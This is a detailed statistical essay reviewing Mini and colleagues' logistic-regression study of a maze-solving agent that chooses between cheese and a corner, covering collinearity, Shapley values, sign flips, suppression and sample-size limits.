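An invented sample has 1,000 mazes where the cheese is near and 1,000 where it is far. The mouse reaches near cheese 90 per cent of the time and far cheese 55 per cent of the time, so its odds of success are more than seven times as high when the cheese is near. A model that ignores distance predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese in every maze, and is right in 72.5 per cent of them. A model that uses the exact success rate for each distance has the same accuracy, because 55 per cent is still above one half and so it also predicts success in every maze.

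The two models differ in average log loss, where lower is better. The model that ignores distance gives cheese a probability of 0.725 in every maze, and its average is 0.588. The model that uses distance has an average of 0.507, because it gives a high probability to near cheese, which the mouse usually goes to, and a lower probability to far cheese. The true probabilities give the best log loss on average, so exaggerated ones don't improve it. If a model gives cheese a probability of 0.99 and the mouse goes elsewhere, that maze alone adds 4.6 to the total.

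The three-feature model shows why accuracy is an especially coarse measure for the mouse. Assuming the features are standardised, and with the other two at their averages, the predicted probability drops below one half when the cheese is just under one standard deviation farther than average from the corner. The path distance from the decision square would need to be about 2.3 standard deviations above average to have the same effect, and the Euclidean distance about 2.6. Few mazes are that extreme, so these two features change which outcome the model predicts mainly in mazes where the cheese's distance from the corner already puts the probability close to 50 per cent. Accuracy therefore understates how much they matter.

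The mouse's actions are random, which also limits how accurate the model can be. In a maze where the mouse reaches the cheese in 60 runs out of 100, even a model with the correct probability would be wrong 40 times. So at 82.4 per cent accuracy, some of the remaining 17.6 per cent error would persist even with a perfect list of features.

The model should also be checked for calibration, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is calibrated, the mouse should reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes where the predicted probability is about 80 per cent. Calibration alone isn't enough, since predicting 71.4 per cent for every maze is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't distinguish between mazes. Checking calibration matters here because logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of distance changes the log-odds by the same amount. If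 the mouse reacted strongly to the first few squares and hardly at all to later ones, the coefficient would average these effects, and the predictions would be too high at some distances and too low at others. Grouping the mazes by distance and comparing predicted with actual success rates would reveal the problem.

Mini and colleagues report accuracies but no log losses, though their figures allow a crude check on calibration. A calibrated model is right, on average, as often as its own probabilities imply. The same spread of log-odds as before implies that the three-feature model should be right about 80 per cent of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 82.4 per cent. The model is therefore not badly overconfident overall, although errors in opposite directions at different distances could be cancelling out.

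### The first model and its unexpected sign

The four-feature model in the March 2023 report was 83.3 per cent accurate on the 2,000 mazes that Mini and colleagues held back for testing, against a baseline of 69.1 per cent. This gain of 14.2 points is larger than the later three-feature model's 11 points, though the two models used different batches of mazes. The team also used test accuracy to choose the features, so the 83.3 per cent figure is slightly inflated.

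| Feature | March model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, Euclidean | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, Euclidean | +1.326 | not included |

The coefficients on the three features that the models share have the same signs and the same order by size, but the one on the distance from cheese to corner is twice as large in March.

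The positive coefficient implies that, if the other distances stay the same, the mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square is farther from the top-right region. Mini and colleagues had expected a negative coefficient, because a decision square far from the region is less like the situations in which the mouse found cheese in training. The two-attraction model predicts a positive one, because a more distant corner should attract the mouse less.

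When the team used this feature alone, its coefficient was negative, as they had expected. But removing it from the four-feature model noticeably reduced accuracy, so they couldn't discard it as useless. They wrote that the result confused them and suggested that it probably came from using too simple a statistical model.

The feature is missing from the later model largely because of the single-feature test. On its own it gave 70.8 per cent accuracy, below the 71.4 per cent baseline, and only the six features that beat the baseline entered the regression from which the team picked its three stable features. That test can easily exclude a real influence, because accuracy is a coarse measure and because a feature may become informative only once other distances are in the model.

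## When features are correlated

Mini and colleagues base their case more on the signs of the coefficients than on their sizes. Dan Braun, a reader of the March 2023 report, commented that coefficients on correlated features can have misleading signs. He suggested plotting the correlations and checking whether the coefficients stay stable when the team fits the model to other data.

The maze features were bound to be correlated, because several of them measure nearly the same thing. To estimate the effect of path distance with straight-line distance held fixed, a regression has to rely on mazes where one is large and the other isn't. If there are few such mazes, noise in the data can change the estimate a lot.

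Mini and colleagues replied that the worry was reasonable, but that the three distances in their later model had stable signs and seemed to be real influences on the mouse. They dropped the March model's fourth feature, the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, and called its positive coefficient a statistical artefact. Braun found the analysis reassuring. The reply is fairly convincing about the three distances the team kept, but its case against the fourth feature is much weaker.

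### The variance inflation factor

The usual measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For each feature it is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of that feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features can predict. If the others predict none of it, the VIF is 1. If they predict three quarters of it, the VIF is 4, and the variance of the feature's estimated coefficient is four times what it would be without the correlation.

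Across the mazes with a decision square, the path distance and the Euclidean distance from that square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. In a model with only these two features, R² would be 0.886², or 0.785, and the VIF would be 1 / 0.215, or about 4.65. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 2.2. The team's 5,239 mazes therefore pin down each coefficient only about as well as 1,130 mazes would if the two distances were uncorrelated. (The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.)

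The team computed variance inflation factors (VIFs) for the three-feature model and for the regression on all six features that individually beat the baseline. The last column gives the coefficients from the six-feature regression.

| Feature | VIF among three | VIF among six | Coefficient among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, Euclidean | 1.05 | 107.96 | −2.522 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | 4.64 | 5.43 | −1.200 |
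| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | 4.66 | 5.16 | −0.523 |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, Euclidean | not included | 107.52 | +0.282 |
| Cheese to corner square, path | not included | 7.88 | +1.142 |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, path | not included | 8.01 | −0.003 |

Mini and colleagues treat a VIF above 4 as a warning, and two of the three features in their main model exceed it. But a VIF only measures how much the correlation increases a coefficient's variance, and with a large sample that variance can still be small. With standardised features, a rough formula for the standard error of a coefficient is √(VIF / (n × w)), where n is the number of mazes and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the model's predicted probabilities p. Based on the spread of log-odds estimated earlier for the three-feature model, w is about 0.14. The standard error for the Euclidean distance to the cheese is then √(4.66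 / (5,239 × 0.14)), or about 0.08. Its coefficient of −0.516 is more than six standard errors below zero, so random error is very unlikely to have reversed the sign, despite the correlation.

The estimates for the other networks are much less precise because each regression used only about 550 mazes. The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.25. Across the thirteen networks, the coefficients on the Euclidean distance to the cheese have a mean of about −0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Random error alone could produce nearly all of that scatter, so the three zeros and the one positive value are weak evidence that those networks treat straight-line distance differently.

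The team fitted the same three features to the 5×5 network twice, once with all 5,239 mazes and once with about 550. The coefficients on path distance and Euclidean distance to the cheese are −0.577 and −0.516 in the larger sample, and −0.348 and −0.745 in the smaller one. The split between the two distances changes a good deal, but both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is a coincidence, but collinearity often produces a similar total with a different split. The combined effect can be estimated well because many mazes have both distances large or both small, but how to divide it is much less certain because few mazes have one large and the other small.

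### Two measurements of almost the same thing

Collinearity is far worse in the six-feature model. The Euclidean distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 region rise and fall almost together. A VIF of 108 means that the other five features predict about 99 per cent of a feature's variance. The 5,239 mazes then estimate that feature's coefficient only about as precisely as 49 mazes would if the feature were uncorrelated with the others.

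Used alone, the cheese's Euclidean distance from the 5×5 region is the best of the eleven predictors, and its coefficient is negative. In the six-feature fit, the coefficient is +0.282, which would suggest that the mouse prefers cheese farther from the region, but the standard error is roughly 0.4, so the sign is very uncertain. The near-duplicate feature has a coefficient of −2.522, and together the two still strongly favour cheese near the top right. Braun described this problem, and Mini and colleagues were right not to interpret the positive sign.

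The paper is almost certainly missing a minus sign in its six-feature regression. It gives the coefficient on the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese as 0.523, but the team's earlier account of the same regression gives −0.523, and the two accounts agree on the other coefficients and the accuracy. A positive value would also contradict the paper's statement that this feature never changed sign. In two closely related fits, the earlier account gives −0.515 and −0.419 for the same feature.

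### How stable were the signs?

Mini and colleagues consulted a statistician, who advised them to add and drop features, see how the accuracy changed, and watch for sign flips. They acknowledged that this procedure isn't fully rigorous.

Their first check was to repeat the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the coefficients of the three features they kept had the same sign every time. This is weaker evidence than the number of splits might suggest, because each split trains on 80 per cent of the same mazes, so any two training sets share about four fifths of their contents. The coefficients from such splits vary around the full-data estimate by only about half a standard error. An estimate just two standard errors from zero would therefore change sign in about one split in 30,000, and 2,000 splits would probably show no change. The check can expose a very unstable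 coefficient, such as the +0.282, but it can't show that a sign would stay the same in new data.

As a second check, Mini and colleagues ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features and counted how often each coefficient changed sign. Their two reports of the result differ. In their reply to Braun, they wrote that the coefficients for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign, while the one for the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner did a few times. In their paper, they wrote that none of the three ever changed sign.

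The two statements may describe different runs. The reply refers to subsets of a "larger set of variables", which could mean all eleven, while the paper refers to subsets of six. Six features have only 63 non-empty subsets, and a given feature appears in 32 of them, so 200 draws from the six must include many repeats. If the coefficient on the cheese-to-corner distance did change sign, it probably did so in subsets that also contained the feature's near-duplicate, where weight can shift between the two with little effect on the model's predictions. The team had good reason to keep the feature anyway, since it contributes more to the model's accuracy than either of the other two.

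As a better test, the team collected a second batch of 10,000 episodes. Most of the pattern held, including the ranking of the features and which ones tended to flip. The exception was the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, which in the second batch could be dropped from the three-feature model without any loss of accuracy. The team reported this in the reply to Braun and said they didn't know why it happened, but in the paper they said of the second batch only that the conclusions held.

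An agent concerned only with discounted reward should ignore Euclidean distance to the cheese. The paper concludes from this feature's coefficient that visual closeness activates the mouse's pursuit of cheese. The coefficient is many standard errors from zero in the first batch, but the team didn't publish the coefficient for the second. It would be more informative than the accuracies about whether the effect appeared again, because a feature can have a real effect on the odds and still contribute little to accuracy.

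### Dividing the gain in accuracy

The three-feature model is 11 percentage points more accurate than a constant guess. A natural next step is to work out how much each feature contributes to that gain. Here, A is the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner, B is the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mini and colleagues published an accuracy for every combination of these features.

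| Features in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| A | 77.3% |
| B | 75.4% |
| C | 76.1% |
| A and B | 81.7% |
| A and C | 81.9% |
| B and C | 75.9% |
| A, B and C | 82.4% |

The team measured importance by dropping one feature at a time from the full model. Dropping A lowered the score by 6.5 points, dropping B by 0.5 and dropping C by 0.7. B and C look unimportant when dropped separately, but dropping both, which leaves only A, lowered the score by 5.1 points, to 77.3 per cent. Each can largely replace the other, so removing one does little harm while the other remains. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, a 2024 paper on measuring feature importance, identifies this as a general weakness of drop-one tests, which can miss the high value of a group of features.

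Adding features one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the credit then depends on the order. If B enters right after A, it adds 4.4 points, but if it enters after A and C, it adds only 0.5. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a feature's gain over every possible order. Three features can enter in six orders:

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
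|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| A, C, B | 5.9 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| B, A, C | 6.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| B, C, A | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 5.8 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| C, B, A | 6.5 | −0.2 | 4.7 |
| **Average** | **6.15** | **2.2** | **2.65** |

The three averages add up to the full 11 points, as Shapley values always do. The cheese's distance from the corner gets more than half the credit, and the two distances to the cheese split the rest almost equally. B and C differ by 0.45 points, which is too little to rank them given the sampling error in the accuracies. Researchers who don't need to separate B and C can treat them as a single feature and average over the two remaining orders, which gives the pair 4.8 points and A 6.2.

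Shapley values are closely related to drop tests. *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that, with a suitable measure of prediction error, a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the error rises when the feature is dropped from each of the smaller models that contain it. The practical drawback is that Shapley values can require many models. Three features need only the eight accuracies above, but all eleven maze features would need 2,048. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) adds that estimating so many quantities from the same data makes it hard to put error bars on the result.

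### Predictive credit and causal influence

A feature that has no influence on the mouse can still have a Shapley value well above zero. Suppose a network responds to path distance and ignores straight-line distance. With invented figures, baseline accuracy is 70 per cent, and it rises to 76 with path distance alone, 75 with straight-line distance alone, and 76 with both. Straight-line distance adds 5 points if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. Path distance adds 6 points if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, so its value is 3.5. Straight-line distance receives over 40 per cent of the credit because it is a good substitute for path distance.

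The drop test handles this case better, since dropping straight-line distance doesn't lower accuracy. But it would also give a very low score to each of two correlated features that both influence the mouse, and researchers can't distinguish the two situations from the accuracies alone. Both methods measure how useful a feature is for predicting the choice, but a feature influences the mouse only if changing it, with everything else held the same, would change what the mouse does.

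Shapley values also depend on which features the researchers list. In an extreme example from *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), one feature produces the whole effect, and the list includes d perfectly correlated features. That feature's Shapley value is only 1/d of its effect, which is close to zero when d is large. If the list for the maze also included an exact duplicate of A, the published accuracies imply that A and its duplicate would get about 3.0 points each and C about 2.7. The cheese's distance from the corner would then look scarcely more important than its distance from the decision square, even though the mouse's behavior hadn't changed. The distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region is nearly a duplicate of A.

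*Decorrelated Variable Importance* prefers drop-one measures, partly because their failures are easier to see. It argues that when features are perfectly correlated, estimating the importance of one of them should be impossible, and an infinitely wide confidence interval is an appropriate answer. B and C have a correlation of 0.886, so they can still be separated somewhat, and the regression coefficients and their standard errors do this more directly than any division of accuracy.

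### Why a true sign can flip

Mini and colleagues kept features whose sign in the joint regression matched their sign when used alone, and they treated a flipped sign as evidence against a feature. This assumes the single-feature sign is correct, but that sign may be misleading because a feature used alone also picks up the effects of everything correlated with it.

Suppose that in standardised units, and with invented coefficients,

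log-odds of cheese = −2 × (cheese to corner) + 1 × (decision square to corner)

and that the two distances have a correlation of 0.5. Such a correlation is plausible, because both distances can be large only in a large maze, and because cheese far from the corner tends to hang off an early part of the route. When the decision square is one standard deviation farther from the corner than average, the cheese is on average half a standard deviation farther away too. The net change in log-odds is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero. Used alone, the decision square's distance from the corner would therefore have no power to predict the outcome. If the correlation were 0.6, the net change would be −0.2, and the single-feature coefficient would be negative although the true effect is +1.

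Statisticians call this suppression. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines a suppressor as a feature that has no association with the outcome on its own but improves prediction in combination with another feature. In the simplest case, x₁ is the outcome plus noise and x₂ is that noise. Knowing x₂ alone does not help predict the outcome, but x₁ − x₂ equals it exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) counts it as an error when a method of explaining predictions ranks a suppressor as important, and finds that many popular methods do so.

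So a flipped sign can have at least three causes. It can be random error, as with the +0.282. The feature may have no influence of its own and help only by cancelling noise in another feature. Or the feature may have a real influence that a correlated feature masks when the researchers look at the first feature alone, as in the invented example.

The fork's distance from the corner behaves much as expected from the example. It doesn't predict choices usefully on its own, and the coefficient for the version in the March model changed from negative to positive when other distances were added.

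The example also suggests why the coefficient on the cheese's distance from the corner is twice as large in the March model as in the later one. If the invented model left out the fork's distance, the coefficient on the cheese's distance would change from −2 to about −1.5, because it would then include part of the opposing effect of the fork's distance.

### Corner distance under another name

Mini and colleagues found that the coefficient for the path distance from the cheese to the corner also changes sign. It is negative when they use this feature alone and positive when they use it with the three features they kept. They concluded that such features don't correspond to meaningful influences on the mouse. However, this coefficient has a natural interpretation based on the geometry of the maze.

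The cheese-to-corner path is always exactly the sum of two others:

path(cheese, corner) = path(cheese, decision square) + path(decision square, corner)

The path to the cheese is already in the model, so the only new information is the length of the path from the decision square to the corner.

To see what this does to the coefficients, suppose a regression gives a weight of +0.05 per step to the cheese-to-corner path and −0.10 per step to the path from the decision square to the cheese. Substituting the identity gives

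0.05 × path(cheese, corner) − 0.10 × path(cheese, decision square) = 0.05 × path(decision square, corner) − 0.05 × path(cheese, decision square)

The right-hand side has the signs that the two-attraction model predicts, and the strange preference for cheese that is a long walk from the corner has disappeared. Apart from the effect of the L1 penalty, replacing the cheese-to-corner path with the path from the decision square to the corner would not change the regression's predictions, and the new feature would have a positive coefficient. Any regression that includes the path to the cheese and gives the cheese-to-corner path a positive weight implies a positive weight on the distance from the decision square to the corner.

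A reader had already suggested something similar in a comment on Mini and colleagues' March report. The reader argued that the positive coefficient on the decision square's distance from the 5×5 region was the counterpart of the negative coefficient on path distance to the cheese, which is the pattern in the two-attraction model. The path identity extends that reading to the cheese-to-corner path. This extension is inferred from the published coefficients, and Mini and colleagues didn't test it.

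We can check the idea further with three of their fits. The first uses the three features they kept, the second adds the cheese-to-corner path, and the third also adds the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region.

| Feature | Three features | Four features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, Euclidean | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
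| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Cheese to corner square, path | not included | +1.099 | +0.038 |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, Euclidean | not included | not included | +1.239 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

If the cheese-to-corner path is a proxy for the fork's distance from the corner, its coefficient should shrink when the model includes a more direct measure of that distance. Adding such a measure reduces the path's coefficient from 1.099 to 0.038, and the new feature has a coefficient of 1.239.

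The identity would also explain why the coefficient on path distance to the cheese roughly doubles, from −0.577 to −1.211, when the length of the cheese-to-corner path is added to the model. With that length held fixed, a fork one step farther from the cheese is also one step closer to the corner. Both differences favour the corner, so the coefficient now combines their effects. When the fork's distance from the 5×5 region is also added, the coefficient moves part of the way back, to −0.911.

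Random error is unlikely to explain the positive coefficient on the cheese-to-corner path. In the six-feature regression, that coefficient is 1.142, with a VIF of 7.88. The rough formula gives a standard error of about 0.1, so the coefficient is around ten standard errors above zero. The coefficient on the cheese's Euclidean distance from the 5×5 region, +0.282, is less than one standard error above zero, so it does look like noise. Both coefficients are sign flips, and the team's rule rejects both.

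Mini and colleagues had two further reasons for setting these features aside. The first was that almost any fourth feature improves accuracy a lot, but several together improve it little more than one does. We should expect this if the features are different measures of the same influence. Adding the cheese-to-corner path to the three-feature model raises accuracy by 1.7 points, and adding the fork's distance from the 5×5 region after that raises it by only 0.4. But B and C also make each other nearly redundant, and the team didn't count this against them. The second reason was that the flipped effects match no intuitive mechanism, but it is fairly intuitive that a corner would attract the mouse less from farther away.

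The drop test doesn't support the team's choice of features either. Dropping the cheese-to-corner path from the four-feature model lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. Dropping the path distance to the cheese from the three-feature model lowers it by 0.5 points, and dropping the Euclidean distance to the cheese lowers it by 0.7. The team counted both of these smaller losses as evidence that the feature matters.

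### Other explanations for the positive coefficient

Even if the coefficient does reflect the distance from the fork to the corner, it may not show that the corner's pull weakens with distance. The outcome in the data is whether the mouse reached the cheese, and to do that it must first reach the fork. For a given route length from the start to the corner, a fork farther from the corner is closer to the start, so the mouse has fewer steps in which to go astray before reaching it. This could raise the mouse's success rate without changing how it chooses at the fork. Adding a column for the length of the path from the start to the fork, or using the probability of the first move at the fork as the outcome, would help separate the two explanations.

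The effects of distance may also be nonlinear. One commenter on the March report guessed that the decision square's distance from the 5×5 region helped a linear model approximate nonlinear relationships. The team's later plots of success against the cheese's position give this some support, since success is nearly perfect inside the training region and doesn't fall off in a straight line outside it. Adding a nonlinear term for the cheese's distance from the corner to the regression would show how much of the positive coefficient remained.

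The fork's distance might also be a noise-cancelling suppressor. The network may respond to the cheese's position in the picture, but the model's feature measures the cheese's distance from the maze's corner, and that corner's position in the picture varies with maze size. The fork's distance from the corner tends to grow with maze size, so including it in the regression could correct the cheese's distance for maze size, even if the network doesn't respond to the fork's distance at all. Adding maze size to the regression would test this.

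These alternatives are serious enough that the positive coefficient doesn't prove that a distant corner attracts the mouse less. But the sign flip alone doesn't establish any of them. Each needs to be tested separately, and researchers who treat every flipped sign as an artefact would stop before running those tests.

### How screening removed the feature

In the later analysis, all four distances from the fork to the corner or its region failed the single-feature test. As in the invented example, a real effect could fail this test because the cheese's distance from the corner cancels it out.

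The cheese-to-corner path passed because it contains the path from the decision square to the cheese, which predicts the outcome well by itself. This feature and the similar path to the 5×5 region were the main remaining ways for the corner's distance to enter the joint regression. The cheese-to-corner path received a large positive coefficient there, and the team then excluded it because the sign had flipped. Both screening steps relied on how features behave alone, which is a poor guide when there is suppression.

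The March analysis instead began with all eleven features in one regression and dropped them one at a time. This tested the fork's distance from the 5×5 region fairly, and the feature survived the test. But drop tests have their own problem when one feature is the exact sum of two others. If the model contains the cheese-to-corner path and the decision-square-to-corner path, subtracting one from the other gives the path to the cheese. Dropping the path to the cheese then removes no information, and without a penalty, the best fit would be just as good. Mini and colleagues nonetheless found that dropping it reduced test accuracy by a non-trivial amount. The L1 penalty might explain this, because rebuilding the missing feature takes two coefficients instead of one. Random error in the fit could also be responsible, or the team's code may measure one of the distances differently, so that the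 sum is no longer exact.

It would be safer to choose the features before looking at their individual accuracies. The two-attraction model requires the path from the fork to the cheese and the path from the fork to the corner, so both should be in the regression whether or not they predict anything alone. The regression can also include the Euclidean distance from the cheese to the corner, to test whether the cheese's position matters beyond those two paths, and the Euclidean distance from the fork to the cheese, to test whether visual closeness matters. The cheese-to-corner path should stay out because it adds no information beyond the other two paths and makes their coefficients harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues' published data would be enough to fit this model. Comparing its log loss on the second batch of episodes with and without the fork-to-corner path would test the corner's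 distance fairly, which the later analysis did not do.

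## When few states are decisive

Mini and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes, and a run through a large maze can take dozens of moves. Very few of these moves help tell the two goals apart, because most just follow a corridor. The 5,239 usable episodes each give one choice, and only about 1,500 of those choices were misses.

Some of these choices are also much more informative than others. A decisive state is one where the goals require different actions and the choice is hard to predict. The filters enforce only the first condition. If the mouse almost always takes cheese that lies one step from the fork, we learn almost nothing about how distance affects the choice by seeing it do so again.

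In a logistic regression, a maze where the mouse reaches the cheese with probability p contributes information about the coefficients in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It therefore takes about 25 mazes where p is 0.99 to provide as much information as one maze where p is 0.5.

The average p(1 − p) across the three-feature model's predictions is about 0.14, compared with 0.25 when both choices are equally likely. The 5,239 mazes therefore carry roughly as much information as 2,900 evenly balanced ones. Path distance and Euclidean distance to the cheese are correlated, so estimating their separate effects requires dividing that number by the VIF of about 4.65. The 10,000 episodes then provide the equivalent of about 630 evenly balanced mazes in which the two distances are uncorrelated.

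### Standard errors for a correlated feature

A rougher version of this calculation needs only the number of mazes, the overall success rate and the VIF. For a standardised feature in a regression without a penalty,

Var(coefficient) ≈ VIF / (n × p(1 − p))

The formula follows from a rule for choosing sample sizes by Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*. With a VIF of 4.65, the standard errors are:

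| Mazes | Success rate | Misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,239 | 71.4% | about 1,500 | 0.07 |
| 550 | 71.4% | about 157 | 0.20 |
| 550 | 95% | about 28 | 0.42 |

The last two rows have the same number of mazes, but the standard error doubles because the agent so rarely misses.

The formula assumes that the mazes are independent, the feature is roughly normally distributed, and its effect is moderate, so that p(1 − p) doesn't change much from maze to maze. It does change for the mouse, so the average of 0.14 gives a standard error of 0.08 for the full sample instead of 0.07. The L1 penalty makes the estimates less variable than the formula implies but biases them toward zero.

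Hsieh and colleagues' rule also gives the number of mazes that researchers need before they start. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a coefficient b at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it is

n ≈ 7.85 × VIF / (p(1 − p) × b²)

Detecting a coefficient of 0.5 takes about 715 mazes when the success rate is 71.4 per cent, and about 3,100 when it is 95 per cent. Samples of 550 mazes are too small in both cases.

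### Events per variable

Medical researchers often use a simpler rule of at least ten "events" per variable. An event is a case of the rarer outcome, and every coefficient except the intercept counts as a variable. The number of events matters more than the total sample size. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* warns that a sample of 100,000 with only 20 events may still give substantially biased coefficients.

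The main regression has three features and about 500 misses per feature. With the same features, a sample of 550 mazes has about 52 misses per feature if the mouse succeeds 71.4 per cent of the time, and about 9 if it succeeds 95 per cent.

The evidence for a threshold of ten events per variable is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares three earlier simulation studies with conflicting results. One supported the rule, another found serious problems mainly at two to four events per variable, and the third found problems even above ten. The paper's own simulations found that ordinary logistic regression exaggerates effects in small samples. With six to ten events per variable, the average exaggeration was about 8 per cent in one set of simulations. It also shrank when more cases of the more common outcome were added,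 although the rule doesn't count those cases.

For an agent with 28 misses, an exaggeration of 8 per cent would turn a coefficient of −0.5 into −0.54. The standard error of 0.42 is a much bigger problem, and the rule of ten doesn't account for it because the rule doesn't include collinearity. Van Smeden and colleagues found that correlated features didn't increase the bias, but they tested correlations only up to 0.25, far below the correlation of 0.886 between the two distances to the cheese.

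### Thirteen small regressions

Mini and colleagues' thirteen regressions on about 550 mazes each include the main 5×5 network, so they add twelve others.

| Training region | Decision square to cheese, path | Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | Cheese to corner square, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
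| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | +0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

The cheese's distance from the corner has a VIF of only 1.05, so its standard error is about 0.10 at a success rate of 71.4 per cent and about 0.20 at 95 per cent. Every coefficient in that column is at least six standard errors below zero, even using the larger standard error. The effect of path distance to the cheese is less certain for individual networks, and the coefficients for the 4×4 and 5×5 networks are less than two standard errors from zero. But all thirteen coefficients are negative, which would be very unlikely if path distance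 had no effect on the outcome.

Euclidean distance to the cheese is the doubtful feature. The standard errors are probably largest in the lower rows, because networks trained with larger regions get the cheese more often. Responding to an account of the statistics by Peli Grietzer, who ran them for the team, a reader predicted that the 15×15 network would get the cheese more than 95 per cent of the time. Turner called this a nice prediction, though he had found a few runs in which that network missed. If 95 per cent is about right, a coefficient of −0.402 or +0.150 is within one standard error of zero.

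Across twelve networks, the average coefficient for Euclidean distance is −0.17, with a standard error of about 0.07 based on the scatter among them. This average excludes the 5×5 network, which the team used to choose the features. It suggests a small tendency to favour cheese that looks close, about a third as strong as the main network's −0.516, though the data can't show which networks have it. An influence left out of the regression could also produce the same tendency in all of them.

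In the main network, Euclidean distance to the cheese has a larger coefficient than path distance in the small sample but a smaller one in the full sample. Neither ranking means much, because collinearity makes the difference between the two coefficients hard to estimate. The coefficients differ by 0.40 in the small sample, with a standard error of about 0.39, and by 0.06 in the full sample, with a standard error of about 0.13.

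### The second batch of episodes

Mini and colleagues' strongest reason for doubting the Euclidean distance effect was that dropping this distance did not reduce accuracy in their second batch of 10,000 episodes. In the first batch, dropping it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 points, while dropping path distance had reduced it by 0.5.

A loss of 0.7 points is about 37 mazes out of 5,239. To judge whether that could be chance, we need the number of mazes where the two models make different predictions, because the others don't affect the comparison. The team didn't publish this number. If the models disagreed in 4 per cent of mazes, or 210, the full model would be right in about 123 of them and the smaller model in about 87. By chance alone, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14 mazes, or 0.28 points. The 0.7-point loss would then be about two and a half standard deviations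 from zero, and the 0.5-point loss less than two.

The way the team split the data may have added more noise. Each split tests a model on about 1,050 mazes, and the model's accuracy varies by about one point depending on which mazes are chosen. Averaging over ten splits, as the team did for the main model, reduces this variation to about 0.3 points. If the smaller models had their own ten splits, chance alone would change the difference between two models by about 0.5 points, as much as the losses in accuracy. Testing both models on the same splits would remove most of this noise.

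The two batches therefore don't clearly contradict each other. Each loss has an error of 0.28 points, so losses of 0.7 and 0 differ by less than two standard errors of the difference. The second result is a good reason not to treat the 0.7-point loss as evidence of a Euclidean effect, but it isn't good evidence that the effect is absent. Given the standard error of 0.08, the unpublished coefficient for the second batch should be between about −0.74 and −0.29. A value near zero would mean that the first estimate was wrong or that the batches differed.

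Running more splits of the first batch wouldn't settle this, because every split draws on the same 1,500 misses. If by chance too many of those misses had a large straight-line distance to the cheese, all the splits would reflect that. Reducing that sampling error requires new mazes, because more splits remove only the noise from splitting.

New mazes are easy to generate for this agent. The team drew seeds from a range of one million, so if about half give usable mazes, there are some 500,000 to choose from. A shortage of decisive states is harder to fix when an agent rarely faces a conflict between its goals, or nearly always resolves it the same way.

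### Separation

In an invented example, an agent reaches the cheese in all 200 mazes where the cheese is near and in 190 of the 200 where it is far. The regression has one feature, which is 1 when the cheese is near and 0 when it is far. The observed odds of success are 19 to 1 when the cheese is far and infinite when it is near, because the agent never misses nearby cheese.

Ordinary logistic regression can't give a finite coefficient here because the fit keeps improving as the coefficient grows. A predicted probability of 0.99 for near cheese fits the 200 successes well, but larger coefficients raise it to 0.999 and then 0.9999, which fit better still.

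Statisticians call this separation, which occurs when some combination of the features perfectly divides the successes from the misses, apart from possible ties on the boundary. As *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) notes, Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that at least one coefficient is infinite if and only if the data are separated. Separation is more likely when effects are strong or an outcome is rare, and both may be true of an agent that nearly always makes the same choice.

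Software doesn't always report the problem. The fitting procedure may stop at a large number that depends on its settings. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* recommends checking for an extremely large standard error.

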